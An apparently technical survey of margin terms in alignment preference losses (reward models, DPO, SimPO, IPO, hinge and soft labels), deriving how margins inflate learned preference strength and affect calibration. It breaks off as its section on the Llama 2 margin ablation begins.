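# Margin terms in alignment losses and the confidence a trained model expresses

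## Preference losses, margin terms and the meanings of confidence

A margin term is a number that a developer subtracts from the difference between two answers' scores in a training loss, the quantity that training reduces. With the margin, the better answer must outscore the other by a set amount. Developers use margin terms in alignment training, which adjusts a language model towards the answers people want. Meta used one in 2023 to train the models that graded answers for Llama 2, its family of chat models, and several methods published since then include one.

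Requiring a model to score the preferred response above the rejected one by a larger margin could plausibly give it stronger preferences. If those preferences are stronger than the ones people hold, or more certain than the model's accuracy justifies, the model is overconfident. Whether margins cause this depends on which loss contains the margin and on what "confidence" means. Papers in this area use both "margin" and "confidence" for several different quantities.

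### From comparisons to a loss

Preference losses use pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another AI model has labelled one answer preferred and the other rejected. Annotators sometimes also record how much better the preferred answer is. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says the most common practice is to discard this information and keep only which answer was preferred.

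A reward model learns from such pairs to score any answer. It is usually a language model with one small extra layer, which outputs a single number instead of the next word. The scores have no natural unit, so the loss needs a rule that connects them to the choices people make. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a score r and that

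P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Δ is the reward gap, the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one. A gap of 0 implies that people would choose the preferred answer 50% of the time, a gap of 1 implies 73%, and gaps of 2 and 3 imply 88% and 95%.

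The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(Δ).

The loss is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.31 at Δ = 1 and 0.05 at Δ = 3. The size of its slope determines how strongly a pair affects the model during training. It equals 1 − σ(Δ), the probability the model gives to the wrong label, which is 0.5 at a tie and 0.12 at Δ = 2.

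The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score has no effect. Multiplying every score by a positive constant keeps the answers in the same order but changes the preference probabilities. For example, doubling the scores turns a 73% preference into an 88% one. A reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher, therefore doesn't measure whether the model overstates how strong the preferences are.

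### Two ways to train the policy

A reward model only scores answers, while the policy, written π, generates them. Developers have two main ways to train the policy from preference pairs.

The older way is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

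The reference policy π_ref is normally the model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from π_ref, as the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over answers y that the policy generates. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

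This objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two answers with a reward gap of Δ. The solution multiplies their odds, relative to the reference, by exp(Δ/β). At β = 0.1 a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The formula also shows how an overstated preference could travel from a reward model into a chat model: doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A developer who retunes β afterwards can undo the doubling completely.

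Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around to express the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The remaining part of each reward, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], is the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference, and negative if less likely. DPO uses the difference between the two implicit rewards as Δ in the same loss, −log σ(Δ), and trains the policy on it directly.

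### The margin losses side by side

In the Llama 2 version the developer subtracts a target margin m from the reward gap, which gives −log σ(Δ − m). The margin depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. Lambert illustrates it with two answers rated 5 and 2 out of 5, for a margin of 3. Llama 2's annotators in fact graded the comparison itself, on four steps from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure", and Meta assigned larger margins to the clearer wins. (Meta dropped the term for Llama 3, Lambert notes, after seeing diminishing improvements from it.)

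Subtracting the margin m has the same effect on the loss as shrinking the score gap Δ by m. At Δ = 2, the gradient with respect to Δ has magnitude 0.12 in the plain loss, 0.27 with m = 1, and 0.73 with m = 3. When the gap equals the margin, the loss is 0.69, the same as for a tie in the plain loss, and it keeps falling as the gap widens.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) applies the same idea to DPO. The offset is α · f(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected one), where f is an increasing function and the scores come from human ratings or an automatic grader, such as a toxicity classifier. Setting α to zero gives ordinary DPO.

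*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference policy and uses a single margin γ for every pair. Its reward is β times the average log-probability per token (a word or word fragment). Long answers tend to have lower total log-probability, so without averaging they would need inflated probabilities to get the higher reward in a pair.

A hinge loss, max(0, δ − Δ), instead falls to zero once the gap Δ reaches the margin δ, after which the pair contributes no gradient. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) applies this loss to the log-probabilities of whole summaries and adds a second term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. RRHF, a related method, uses the same hinge with a margin of zero and length-normalised log-probabilities.

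The squared loss comes from identity preference optimisation (IPO), which *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed as a remedy for overfitting in DPO. The loss rises whether the gap falls short of the target or overshoots it. In IPO, τ replaces β as the coefficient of the KL penalty. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that the target, in units of implicit reward, is ½ for every pair, however clear or doubtful the preference was.

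Contrastive losses compare the preferred answer with several rejected answers. The model gives each answer a score s, and the developer adds a margin m to each rejected answer's score. The loss is the negative log of the preferred answer's share of the summed exponentials of these scores. With one rejected answer, dividing the numerator and denominator of that share by exp(s₊), where s₊ is the preferred answer's score, gives −log σ(Δ − m), the Llama 2 form. Amini and colleagues trace this family to the "softmax margin" that Gimpel and Smith introduced in 2010, but note that the match holds only for nonnegative margins.

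In the table, y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one, and the prompt is left out for brevity.

| Loss | Reward gap Δ | Loss for one pair | Source of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 reward model | r(y₊) − r(y₋) | −log σ(Δ − m) | Annotator's rating of the pair |
| DPO with an offset | β log[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β log[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)] | −log σ(Δ − m) | Scaled difference between two scores |
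| SimPO | β × (mean log-probability per token of y₊ − that of y₋) | −log σ(Δ − γ) | One constant |
| Hinge (SLiC-HF) | log π(y₊) − log π(y₋) | max(0, δ − Δ), plus a regulariser | One constant |
| Squared (IPO) | h = the DPO gap before multiplying by β | (h − 1/(2τ))² | One constant, tied to the KL coefficient |
| Softmax with margin | s₊ − sⱼ for each rejected answer j | −log[exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ + mⱼ))] | Cost of each rejected answer |

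The margin values in these losses are not comparable. Zhao and colleagues set δ to 1.0, which the policy meets once the preferred summary as a whole is 2.7 times as likely as the other. Meng and colleagues recommend a γ between 0.5 and 1.5 with β between 2.0 and 2.5. With γ = 1, β = 2 and two 100-token answers, the average log-probabilities must differ by 0.5 per token, or 50 over the whole answer, so the preferred answer must be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely as the rejected one. In DPO with β = 0.1, an offset of 1 requires the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one to be 22,000 times those under the reference policy, whatever those odds were. In a reward model, a margin of 1 applies only to scores and involves no text probabilities.

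Two papers interpret σ(Δ − m) as different probabilities. Meng and colleagues write it as the probability that the preferred answer wins, and note that the statistical literature on Bradley-Terry models calls such a constant a home advantage, which here goes to the rejected answer. The analogy is a bit strained, because everyone knows the home team before a match, whereas here only the label determines which answer gets the advantage. If two answers have equal scores and the margin is 1, this reading gives each a 27% probability of winning, which adds up to only 54%. Amini and colleagues add random noise to each score and prove that σ(Δ − m) is the probability that the preferred answer finishes ahead by more than m, so the remaining 46% covers the cases in which neither answer leads by that much. On this reading, σ(Δ) is still the probability of being preferred, and it is the sensible probability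 to compute for a new pair that has no label yet.

### Three quantities called "margin"

The developer picks the target margin, or derives it from ratings, before training, while the reward gap measures what the model learned. Many papers call both the margin, though a sentence such as "the margin grew during training" can only refer to the gap. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) uses "margin" for the learned gap in log-probability between two answers, and writes SimPO's target margin as μ because γ already denotes something else in its notation.

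The logit margin is also a measurement. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and the logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest. A logit margin of 4 makes the top token about 55 times as likely as the runner-up. Unlike the reward gap, which compares two complete answers from a dataset, the logit margin compares two candidate tokens at one position, and neither needs to appear in any preference pair.

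Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, use both measurements, which they call "implicit reward margin" and "logit margin", and add a ceiling on the reward gap. Their loss is −log σ(min(Δ, M_max)), where M_max is lower for prompts on which the reference policy was unsure. Once a pair's gap exceeds the ceiling, the pair contributes no gradient. The paper calls this ceiling a margin bound, and it is a setting, as a target margin is. But it limits the gap, whereas a target margin requires a larger one, so experiments with such a ceiling do not test a target margin.

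### Four readings of confidence

For a reward model, confidence most naturally means σ(Δ), the preference probability implied by the reward gap Δ. One can compute the same quantity for a policy trained with DPO from its implicit rewards.

A chat model's users see its answer but never that number. The closest equivalent is the probability the policy gave to the words in its answer. Huang and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, exp((1/T) Σ log p(token)), where T is the number of tokens, so that long answers do not get low values just because they are long. For example, four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.78.

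These two readings can diverge completely. Suppose the reference policy would write a rejected answer once in 10²⁰ attempts, and DPO makes that answer a hundred thousand times rarer while the preferred answer's probability stays the same. With β = 0.1, the reward gap rises from 0 to 1.15 and the implied preference from 50% to 76%. The policy's everyday answers need not have changed, since it had almost no chance of writing the rejected one. Real training adjusts shared parameters, so it may also change ordinary answers, but the loss formula alone does not determine by how much.

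The reward gap does not determine which of the two answers the policy is more likely to write, because DPO and IPO both measure change relative to the reference policy. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's optimum adds a constant 1/(2τ) to the reference policy's log-ratio of preferred to rejected answer. With τ = 0.1, the constant is 5, so a reference log-ratio of −8 becomes −3. The rejected answer is then still about 20 times as likely as the preferred one, even though the loss is zero. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, ranking the answers by reward and by average log-probability gave the same order for only about half of the training pairs.

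A third meaning of confidence is the confidence a model states in words, such as "I'm 90% sure" or a hedge like "possibly". These words are part of the generated text, so a policy can write "I'm not certain, but it may be Lyon" while giving every token in the sentence a probability of 0.99. Preference training affects such phrases most directly when annotators like or dislike them, and a margin would strengthen that effect only on pairs where the two responses differ in how they express confidence.

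The fourth meaning of confidence is how sharply a model's refusal rate rises as requests go from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous. The rise can be gradual or abrupt. For example, one model might refuse 38% of requests just below its threshold and 62% just above it, while another with the same threshold refuses 2% and 98%. The two may refuse the same share of requests overall, but the second treats borderline cases as if they were clear ones. A high refusal rate, in contrast, may only mean that the threshold is set cautiously.

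A margin in a reward model's loss may change σ(Δ) without changing confidence in any of the other senses. If the margin scales up all the scores by the same factor, and the developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several sampled answers, the picks stay the same. Under RLHF with a fixed β, the larger score differences would move the policy further from the reference.

### Calibration

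A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Zhao and colleagues use "calibration" differently, to mean training a model to give better answers a higher likelihood. Their method can achieve this even if the model's probabilities don't match how often it is right.

The common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages those distances, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

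ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with a confidence of 0.95 and five with a confidence of 0.55, and gets three right in each group. Accuracy is 0.60 in both groups, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.35 in the first and 0.05 in the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) is half of 0.35 plus half of 0.05, or 0.20. The first group is overconfident and the second slightly underconfident, but ECE counts both gaps as error. A rise in ECE therefore doesn't establish overconfidence without a check of whether confidence is above or below accuracy.

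The same arithmetic works for a reward model, with σ(Δ) as the confidence and agreement with human labels as the accuracy. If a model has a gap of about 2 on each of a hundred pairs and people agree with it on 70 of them, its confidence is about 88% but its accuracy is 70%. Measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the problem, and accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported for neural network classifiers. The simplest fix, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. It does not change classification accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. In the example, dividing every reward score by about 2.4 would lower the confidence from 88% to 70%. A single divisor cannot correct errors that run in opposite directions on different pairs, as when a model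 is underconfident about clear wins and overconfident about near-ties.

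## Theory: what a margin does to the preference strength a loss teaches

Dividing every score by one number corrects a reward model's confidence only if all its score gaps are wrong by roughly the same factor. So it matters whether a margin scales every gap by the same factor or inflates some more than others. We can derive this algebraically for the gaps that minimise the loss, but whether training reaches those gaps depends on how many labels each pair has.

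### The gap that minimises the loss

Suppose many people compare answers A and B, and a fraction p of them prefer A. Let Δ be A's score minus B's. Each vote for A contributes −log σ(Δ − m) to the loss. Each vote for B contributes −log σ(−Δ − m), because for those voters B is the preferred answer and the gap changes sign. The average loss is

L(Δ) = −p log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ − m).

At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives

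p σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p) σ(m + Δ).

The left side is the upward pull on Δ from the people who chose A, and the right side is the downward pull from those who chose B. Substituting u = e^Δ turns the condition into a quadratic equation in u, and its positive root is

e^Δ = [(2p − 1) + √((2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)e^(−2m))] / [2(1 − p)e^(−m)].

When m = 0, the right side reduces to p/(1 − p), the odds of choosing A, so Δ is their logarithm (the log-odds, or logit) and σ(Δ) equals p. The plain Bradley-Terry loss therefore teaches the exact share of people who prefer A.

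The formula comes from work on ordinary two-class classifiers that predates language-model alignment. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2012) derived it in *Coherence Functions with Applications in Large-Margin Classification Methods* for a family of smooth losses that runs from the logistic loss to the hinge loss. This section applies it to preference pairs, and the worked numbers below are new calculations from the formulas, not measurements of trained models.

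The table gives σ(Δ) at the best gap, with the gap itself in brackets.

| Share preferring A | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 (0) | 0.50 (0) | 0.50 (0) |
| 60% | 0.60 (0.41) | 0.68 (0.73) | 0.91 (2.32) |
| 75% | 0.75 (1.10) | 0.86 (1.78) | 0.98 (3.70) |
| 90% | 0.90 (2.20) | 0.96 (3.10) | 0.99 (5.08) |

With a margin of 3, a reward model that fits its data perfectly turns a 60–40 split into a 91% preference. The model is badly overconfident if σ(Δ) is read as the share of people who agree. An even split stays at 50%, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the sign of the optimal reward gap always matches the majority preference. A constant margin therefore doesn't reduce accuracy at the optimum, so an accuracy benchmark can't detect the inflated preferences.

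### Near-ties stretch and clear wins shift

Solving the same condition for the log-odds shows how the inflation varies:

log[p/(1 − p)] = log(1 + e^(Δ−m)) − log(1 + e^(−Δ−m)).

Near Δ = 0, the right side is approximately 2Δ/(1 + e^m). So when people are almost evenly split on a pair, the margin multiplies the gap by about (1 + e^m)/2, which is 1.9 at m = 1 and 10.5 at m = 3. At m = 3, a 51% majority among people becomes a 60% preference in the model, and a 55% majority becomes 83%. When Δ is far above m, the right side is approximately Δ − m, so the margin adds about m to an already large gap.

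A margin therefore does not rescale every gap by the same factor. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with any positive margin, the best gap rises faster with p than the log-odds do, at every value of p. The excess is greatest at an even split and shrinks as agreement becomes complete.

How well temperature scaling corrects this depends on the size of m. At m = 1, the gaps for the 60%, 75% and 90% pairs are too large by factors of 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4. Dividing them all by 1.6 gives 61%, 75% and 87%, which is close enough for most purposes. At m = 3, the factors are 5.7, 3.4 and 2.3. Dividing by 3.4 corrects the 75% pair but leaves the 60% pair at 66% and the 90% pair at 82%. The rescaled model would be overconfident about doubtful pairs and underconfident about clear ones, though its average confidence might still look fine.

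Larger margins shrink the relative differences between pairs. At m = 10, the best gaps for the three pairs are 9.3, 10.7 and 12.1, and σ(Δ) exceeds 0.9999 for all of them. Relative to the margin, the gap is nearly the same for every majority, as it is under a hinge loss.

In SimPO, these gaps correspond to much more extreme differences in text probability. For β = 2, two 100-token answers and a 60–40 split, the best gap without a margin is 0.41, which makes the policy about 600 million times as likely to write the preferred answer as the other. With γ = 1, the best gap is 0.73 and the ratio is about 8 × 10¹⁵. Both ratios are far from the 60–40 split, mostly because SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, and the margin widens the discrepancy.

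### Recovering the share from the gap

If everyone knows that the loss had a constant margin m, nobody needs to read the gap through the plain sigmoid. The minimum condition gives the share directly:

p = σ(m + Δ) / [σ(m + Δ) + σ(m − Δ)].

For a gap of 1.78 and m = 1, the plain sigmoid gives 86%. The formula gives 0.942 / (0.942 + 0.314) = 75%, the share that produced the gap.

A loss for probability forecasts is proper if a forecaster minimises the expected loss by stating the true probability. Many models output an unbounded score, so they also need a link, a curve that connects scores to probabilities. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) shows that any differentiable loss that depends only on the signed score can be proper under exactly one link, barring flat stretches in the loss. Applied to −log σ(Δ − m), this result gives the formula above. Reid and Williamson add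 that any other link will be inconsistent. When m is positive, both σ(Δ) and σ(Δ − m) fall into this category.

Scores trained with a margin still carry information about preference strength, but the margin changes how score gaps convert to preference probabilities. A developer who converts them as if there were no margin gets overconfident probabilities. Using the scores directly in RLHF passes the inflated gaps to the policy without any correction.

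Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos (2015) argue in *A View of Margin Losses as Regularizers of Probability Estimates* that margins improve probability estimates. A model trained on limited data has some error in its scores, and a given error changes the probability less when the curve from scores to probabilities is flatter. They call the inverse of the curve's slope the regularisation strength, and relate its value at a score of zero to what they call the loss margin, −φ′(0)/φ″(0), where φ is the loss as a function of the gap. For the Llama 2 form, the loss margin is 1 + e^m and the strength at zero is twice that, which gives 4 with no margin, 7.4 at m = 1 and 42 at m = 3. An error of 0.5 in the gap of a tied pair shifts the estimated share by about 12 percentage points with no margin, and by about 1 point at m = 3.

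This benefit requires the matched formula. Under the plain sigmoid, the same error still shifts the estimate by 12 points. The benefit also requires the score errors to stay the same size when the margin grows, which is the weaker part of the argument. A margin of 3 stretches the gaps of near-ties about tenfold. If it also stretches their errors tenfold, the two effects cancel. In the simplest case, each pair has its own freely adjustable gap and a batch of votes. The effects then cancel exactly, because every loss with an invertible curve returns the observed share of votes. Any real advantage must come from how the margin interacts with limits on the model, such as penalties on large weights.

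Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos also prove that the strength at zero is a lower bound on the strength everywhere, but only for curves that are steepest at zero. The matched curve doesn't meet that condition when the margin is above ln 2, or about 0.69. It is then flatter around a tie than further out, and at m = 3 its slope at Δ = 3 is nearly five times its slope at zero. Most of the range that Meng and colleagues recommend for γ is above this threshold.

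Zhang and colleagues compared margin and no-margin estimates in simulations. They trained on 100 artificial examples, tested on 900, and repeated this 100 times on each of two data sets. In one data set, every example's true probability of a positive label was either 0.8 or 0.2. Their smooth margin loss, with its outputs converted to probabilities by the matched curve, gave better probability estimates and fewer classification errors than the alternatives, which included penalised logistic regression. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the logistic regression figures came from an earlier paper and covered only 66 of the 100 runs, and the methods didn't all use the same penalty.

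### Home advantage, ties and noisy scores

A margin would be easier to defend if it described how people make comparisons. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, say that rating-based margins are ad hoc and not based on any such description. There are at least three candidate descriptions, and they fit the loss to different degrees.

Home advantage, a reading of the margin that Meng and colleagues mention, is a poor model for it because the label decides which answer gets the advantage. If B is at home with an advantage of h, A wins with probability σ(Δ − h), so the best gap is h plus the log-odds that A wins. Home advantage therefore shifts every gap by h in the same direction, and if two teams win equally often, their gap is h and the visiting team is the better one. In a preference loss, two answers that win equally often have a gap of zero, and the margin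 pushes the other gaps away from zero on both sides.

*DPO Unchained* (2025) nonetheless fits SimPO's margin into a theory that combines proper losses with axioms about human choice. One of its lemmas shows that adding a constant to one of the two partial losses (the penalties for the two possible outcomes) keeps the loss proper but shifts the curve from gaps to probabilities sideways. The choice model remains valid as long as γ is not negative. The margin therefore has some theoretical basis, but the probability in that model comes from the shifted curve, so the result does not justify reading σ(Δ) as the share of people who prefer A.

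The second candidate is a model of ties, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967. A judge who sees too small a difference between two items declares a tie. The three outcomes have these probabilities:

- A wins: σ(Δ − m)
- B wins: σ(−Δ − m)
- tie: 1 − σ(Δ − m) − σ(−Δ − m)

For a pair with a clear winner, the negative log-likelihood under this model is exactly the margin loss. Afsharrad and colleagues propose an ordered logit model, a standard statistical model for graded answers. It has the same form as this model when there is one grade of preference on each side and a symmetric band for ties, so the margin loss is part of the alternative they propose.

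The margin loss leaves out the ties in the full model. Suppose people follow that model, with m = 1 and a true gap of 1. Then 50% choose A, 12% choose B and 38% declare a tie. A developer who fits the full model gets the gap right. If the developer discards the ties, A wins 81% of the remaining votes. The plain loss then gives a gap of 1.43, and the margin loss gives 2.21. The margin makes the estimate worse because the discarded ties were the only evidence that many people saw little difference.

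The third candidate is the noise argument of Amini and colleagues, in which σ(Δ − m) is the chance that A's noisy score beats B's by more than m. The noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, which is where the sigmoid comes from. The argument matches the tie model if the noisy scores are what a judge perceives. A label would then have to record that A seemed better by more than m. An annotator who ticks "significantly better" reports roughly that, but one forced to pick between two answers reports only which seemed better. A constant margin treats the forced choice as if it were the stronger report.

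### One score per answer

The analysis so far has treated each pair's gap separately. But a reward model gives each answer one score, so the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Log-odds under the Bradley-Terry model add up in the same way, but the gaps that minimize a loss with a margin don't, because the margin stretches small gaps by a larger factor than large ones.

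If 60% of people prefer answer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 69% prefer A to C, because the odds of 1.5 multiply to 2.25. With no margin, the score gaps that minimize the loss are 0.41 for A over B, 0.41 for B over C and 0.81 for A over C. The first two add up to the third, apart from rounding, so one set of scores can fit all three. With a margin of m = 3, the gaps become 2.32, 2.32 and 3.23. No set of scores can fit all three, because the first two add up to 4.64.

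If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the loss is minimized at compromise gaps of about 1.81, 1.81 and 3.61. The recovery formula then returns 56%, 56% and 74% instead of the exact shares of 60%, 60% and 69%. These errors are much smaller than those from the plain sigmoid, which gives 86%, 86% and 97%, but their size depends on which pairs the data set contains. The same constraint holds for a policy trained with an offset in DPO, where each answer has a single implicit reward.

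### Margins that depend on the rating

Afsharrad and colleagues list one set of margins from the Llama 2 work: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". If people's ratings track how widely they agree, such a scheme avoids the worst of the inflation near ties. A 55–45 pair that everyone rates as negligible has a margin of 0 and keeps its 55%. A 90–10 pair with a margin of 3 goes to 99%, which overstates the share by about nine percentage points, and this overstatement shrinks as agreement approaches 100%. However, the score gaps of such clear pairs still grow by almost 3, and RLHF depends on the gaps rather than the shares.

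Ratings measure how strongly each person feels, however, and p measures how many people are on each side. These can come apart. Let m_A be the margin for people who chose A and m_B the margin for people who chose B. The minimum condition becomes

p σ(m_A − Δ) = (1 − p) σ(m_B + Δ).

At an even split, the best gap is Δ = (m_A − m_B)/2. If half the annotators find A significantly better and the other half find B negligibly better, the gap is 1.5 and σ(Δ) is 82%. If 45% find A significantly better and 55% find B negligibly better, the best gap is 0.96 in favour of A, the minority's choice. So σ(Δ) no longer estimates the share of people who prefer A, and the sign of Δ is no longer guaranteed to follow the majority. This may still be a reasonable result, since it counts how strongly people prefer a response as well as how many do.

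The recovery formula also fails. Suppose 90% of people prefer A and everyone calls the difference negligible. The margin is 0 and the gap is 2.20. If instead 59% prefer A and everyone on both sides calls the difference significant, the margin is 3 and the gap is again about 2.20. A new pair has no ratings, so we can't tell from its gap whether people nearly agree or are closely divided with strong preferences on both sides.

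The ordered logit model instead gives each grade a band with two edges. If "slightly better" covers perceived differences between 1 and 2, the loss for a single such rating is lowest at a gap of 1.5 and rises on either side. The margin version has only the lower edge, so a gap of 10 on a "slightly better" pair has a lower loss than a gap of 1.5. The two versions give the same loss only for the top grade, which has no upper edge. A version of the problem returns when the edges are learned from data. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if some solution puts every training pair in its correct band, the unregularised loss has unbounded solutions, and they add a penalty to prevent this.

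Wang and colleagues, who built the HelpSteer2 preference data set, also tried multiplying a pair's loss by a weight instead of subtracting a margin. If all the votes on a pair have the same weight, the weight cancels when the loss is minimized, and the best gap is the plain log-odds. A weight of 3 then makes the pair count for more during training without changing the preference strength it teaches. If the two sides rate the difference differently, so that votes for A have weight w_A and votes for B have weight w_B, the best gap is the log-odds plus log(w_A/w_B).

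### Hinge, squared and soft-label losses

With the hinge loss max(0, δ − Δ), when p exceeds one half, the average loss falls steadily as the gap rises to δ, and increases beyond δ if anyone disagrees with the majority. The best gap is therefore δ whether the majority is 51% or 99%, so the loss teaches the model which answer most people prefer but not how widely they agree. At exactly 50%, every gap between −δ and δ is equally good.

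Bartlett and Tewari (2007), in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*, show that this defect follows from a useful property of the hinge loss. Support vector machines, which made the hinge loss popular, can discard many of their training examples after fitting because those examples have no effect on the result. Bartlett and Tewari prove that a loss can't allow this over a range of probabilities and also let one recover the probabilities in that range. Their intermediate example, a mixture of one third squared hinge and two thirds hinge, lets one recover shares between 25% and 75% but doesn't distinguish among majorities above 75%.

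The squared loss in IPO has a target of 1/(2τ) for the log-ratio gap h. Its best gap is the average of the target and its negative, weighted by votes:

h = (2p − 1)/(2τ).

The share is then p = ½ + τh, so one can recover it from the gap h at every level of agreement. The gap grows linearly with p and stops at the target, whereas log-odds grow without limit. Going from 90% to 99% agreement raises the log-odds from 2.2 to 4.6, but the IPO gap only from 80% to 98% of its target. The gaps also don't add up exactly. In the example with three answers, the best gaps are 20%, 20% and 38% of the target, but the first two sum to 40%. The mismatch is small for mild preferences and grows for strong ones.

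A soft-label loss replaces the annotator's verdict with a probability q below 1:

−q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log σ(−Δ).

With a soft label q, the loss is lowest when the gap equals the logit of q. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, set q to the sigmoid of a scaled difference in quality scores, so the best gap is that scaled difference. Despite its name, the method subtracts nothing from the gap inside the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example labels for four grades of preference, which correspond to gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. These resemble the Llama 2 margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but training stops widening the gap at these values, whereas it can widen the gap past a margin.

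Soft labels can cause the opposite error. If 75% of people prefer A and the developer gives each vote a label of 0.85, the effective share preferring A falls to 0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15, or 67.5%. The disagreement between people already reflects the uncertainty, so softening each vote counts it twice.

The next table compares the best gaps. The last column is for a pair with one vote and no others.

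| Loss | 60% prefer A | 75% | 90% | One vote for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, no margin | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 | no finite optimum |
| Logistic, m = 1 | 0.73 | 1.78 | 3.10 | no finite optimum |
| Hinge, δ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | any gap of 1 or more |
| Squared, as a share of its target | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Soft label, q = 0.85 for each vote | 0.28 | 0.73 | 1.27 | 1.73 |

### Pairs with only one label

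In many preference data sets each pair has one label, so p is 1 and the loss −log σ(Δ − m) keeps falling as the gap grows. Kim and colleagues point out that even without a margin, a target probability of 1 requires an infinite gap, which invites overfitting. Adding a margin does not fix this.

The margin m changes how strongly the loss pushes the gap Δ wider at each stage of training. The gradient weight, σ(m − Δ), never reaches zero, so the loss keeps pushing even after the gap exceeds the margin. At a gap of 3, the weight is 0.05 with no margin and 0.50 with m = 3. For very large gaps, the ratio of the weight with a margin to the weight without one approaches e^m, which is about 20 for m = 3.

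In a simple model, the gap is one free number that starts at zero and rises at a speed equal to its gradient weight. Without a margin, it reaches 0.44 after 1 unit of time, 2.18 after 10 and 6.90 after 1,000. With m = 3, it reaches 0.92, 4.68 and 9.90 at the same times. The margin roughly doubles the gap at first, and after long training it adds almost exactly m. Because the pair has one label, the gap grows this way whether 51% or 99% of people would have agreed with that label. Margins that grow with the rating would then push the scores of clear winners and losers further apart, which fits the split distribution of scores that Meta saw in its Llama 2 reward models.

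Real reward models share parameters between pairs, so a pair with one label isn't isolated. If a model can't distinguish two hundred similar pairs, and 60% of their labels favour the more detailed answer, training involves the same trade-off as if two hundred people had voted on one pair. Zhang and colleagues simulated a similar case. They placed between 33 and 257 points along a line, drew one random label for each from a smoothly varying probability, and fitted a smooth function with their margin loss. As the number of points grew, the fitted scores approached the best gaps predicted by the formula, and the recovered probabilities approached the true ones.

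A large language model can both learn a general pattern across similar pairs and memorise individual pairs. To the extent that it learns the pattern, a margin widens the gaps on near-ties most, as in the first table. To the extent that it memorises, the gaps on its training pairs grow for as long as training continues, and the margin makes them grow faster. Comparing the gaps on training pairs with those on held-out pairs labelled by several people would separate the two effects.

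## Experiments that switch the margin on and off in reward models

A margin should widen the gaps between a reward model's scores if training gets close to the minimum of the loss. Researchers can test this directly with an ablation, training the same model on the same pairs with and without the margin. Several teams have done this since 2023, but nearly all of them compared accuracy, which a constant margin doesn't change at the optimum. Their results therefore provide much evidence about whether margins are useful but little about how they affect confidence.

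### The Llama 2 ablation

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, trained three versions of the helpfulness reward model for Meta's chat models, with no margin, small margins and large margins. The ablation did not cover the separate safety reward model.

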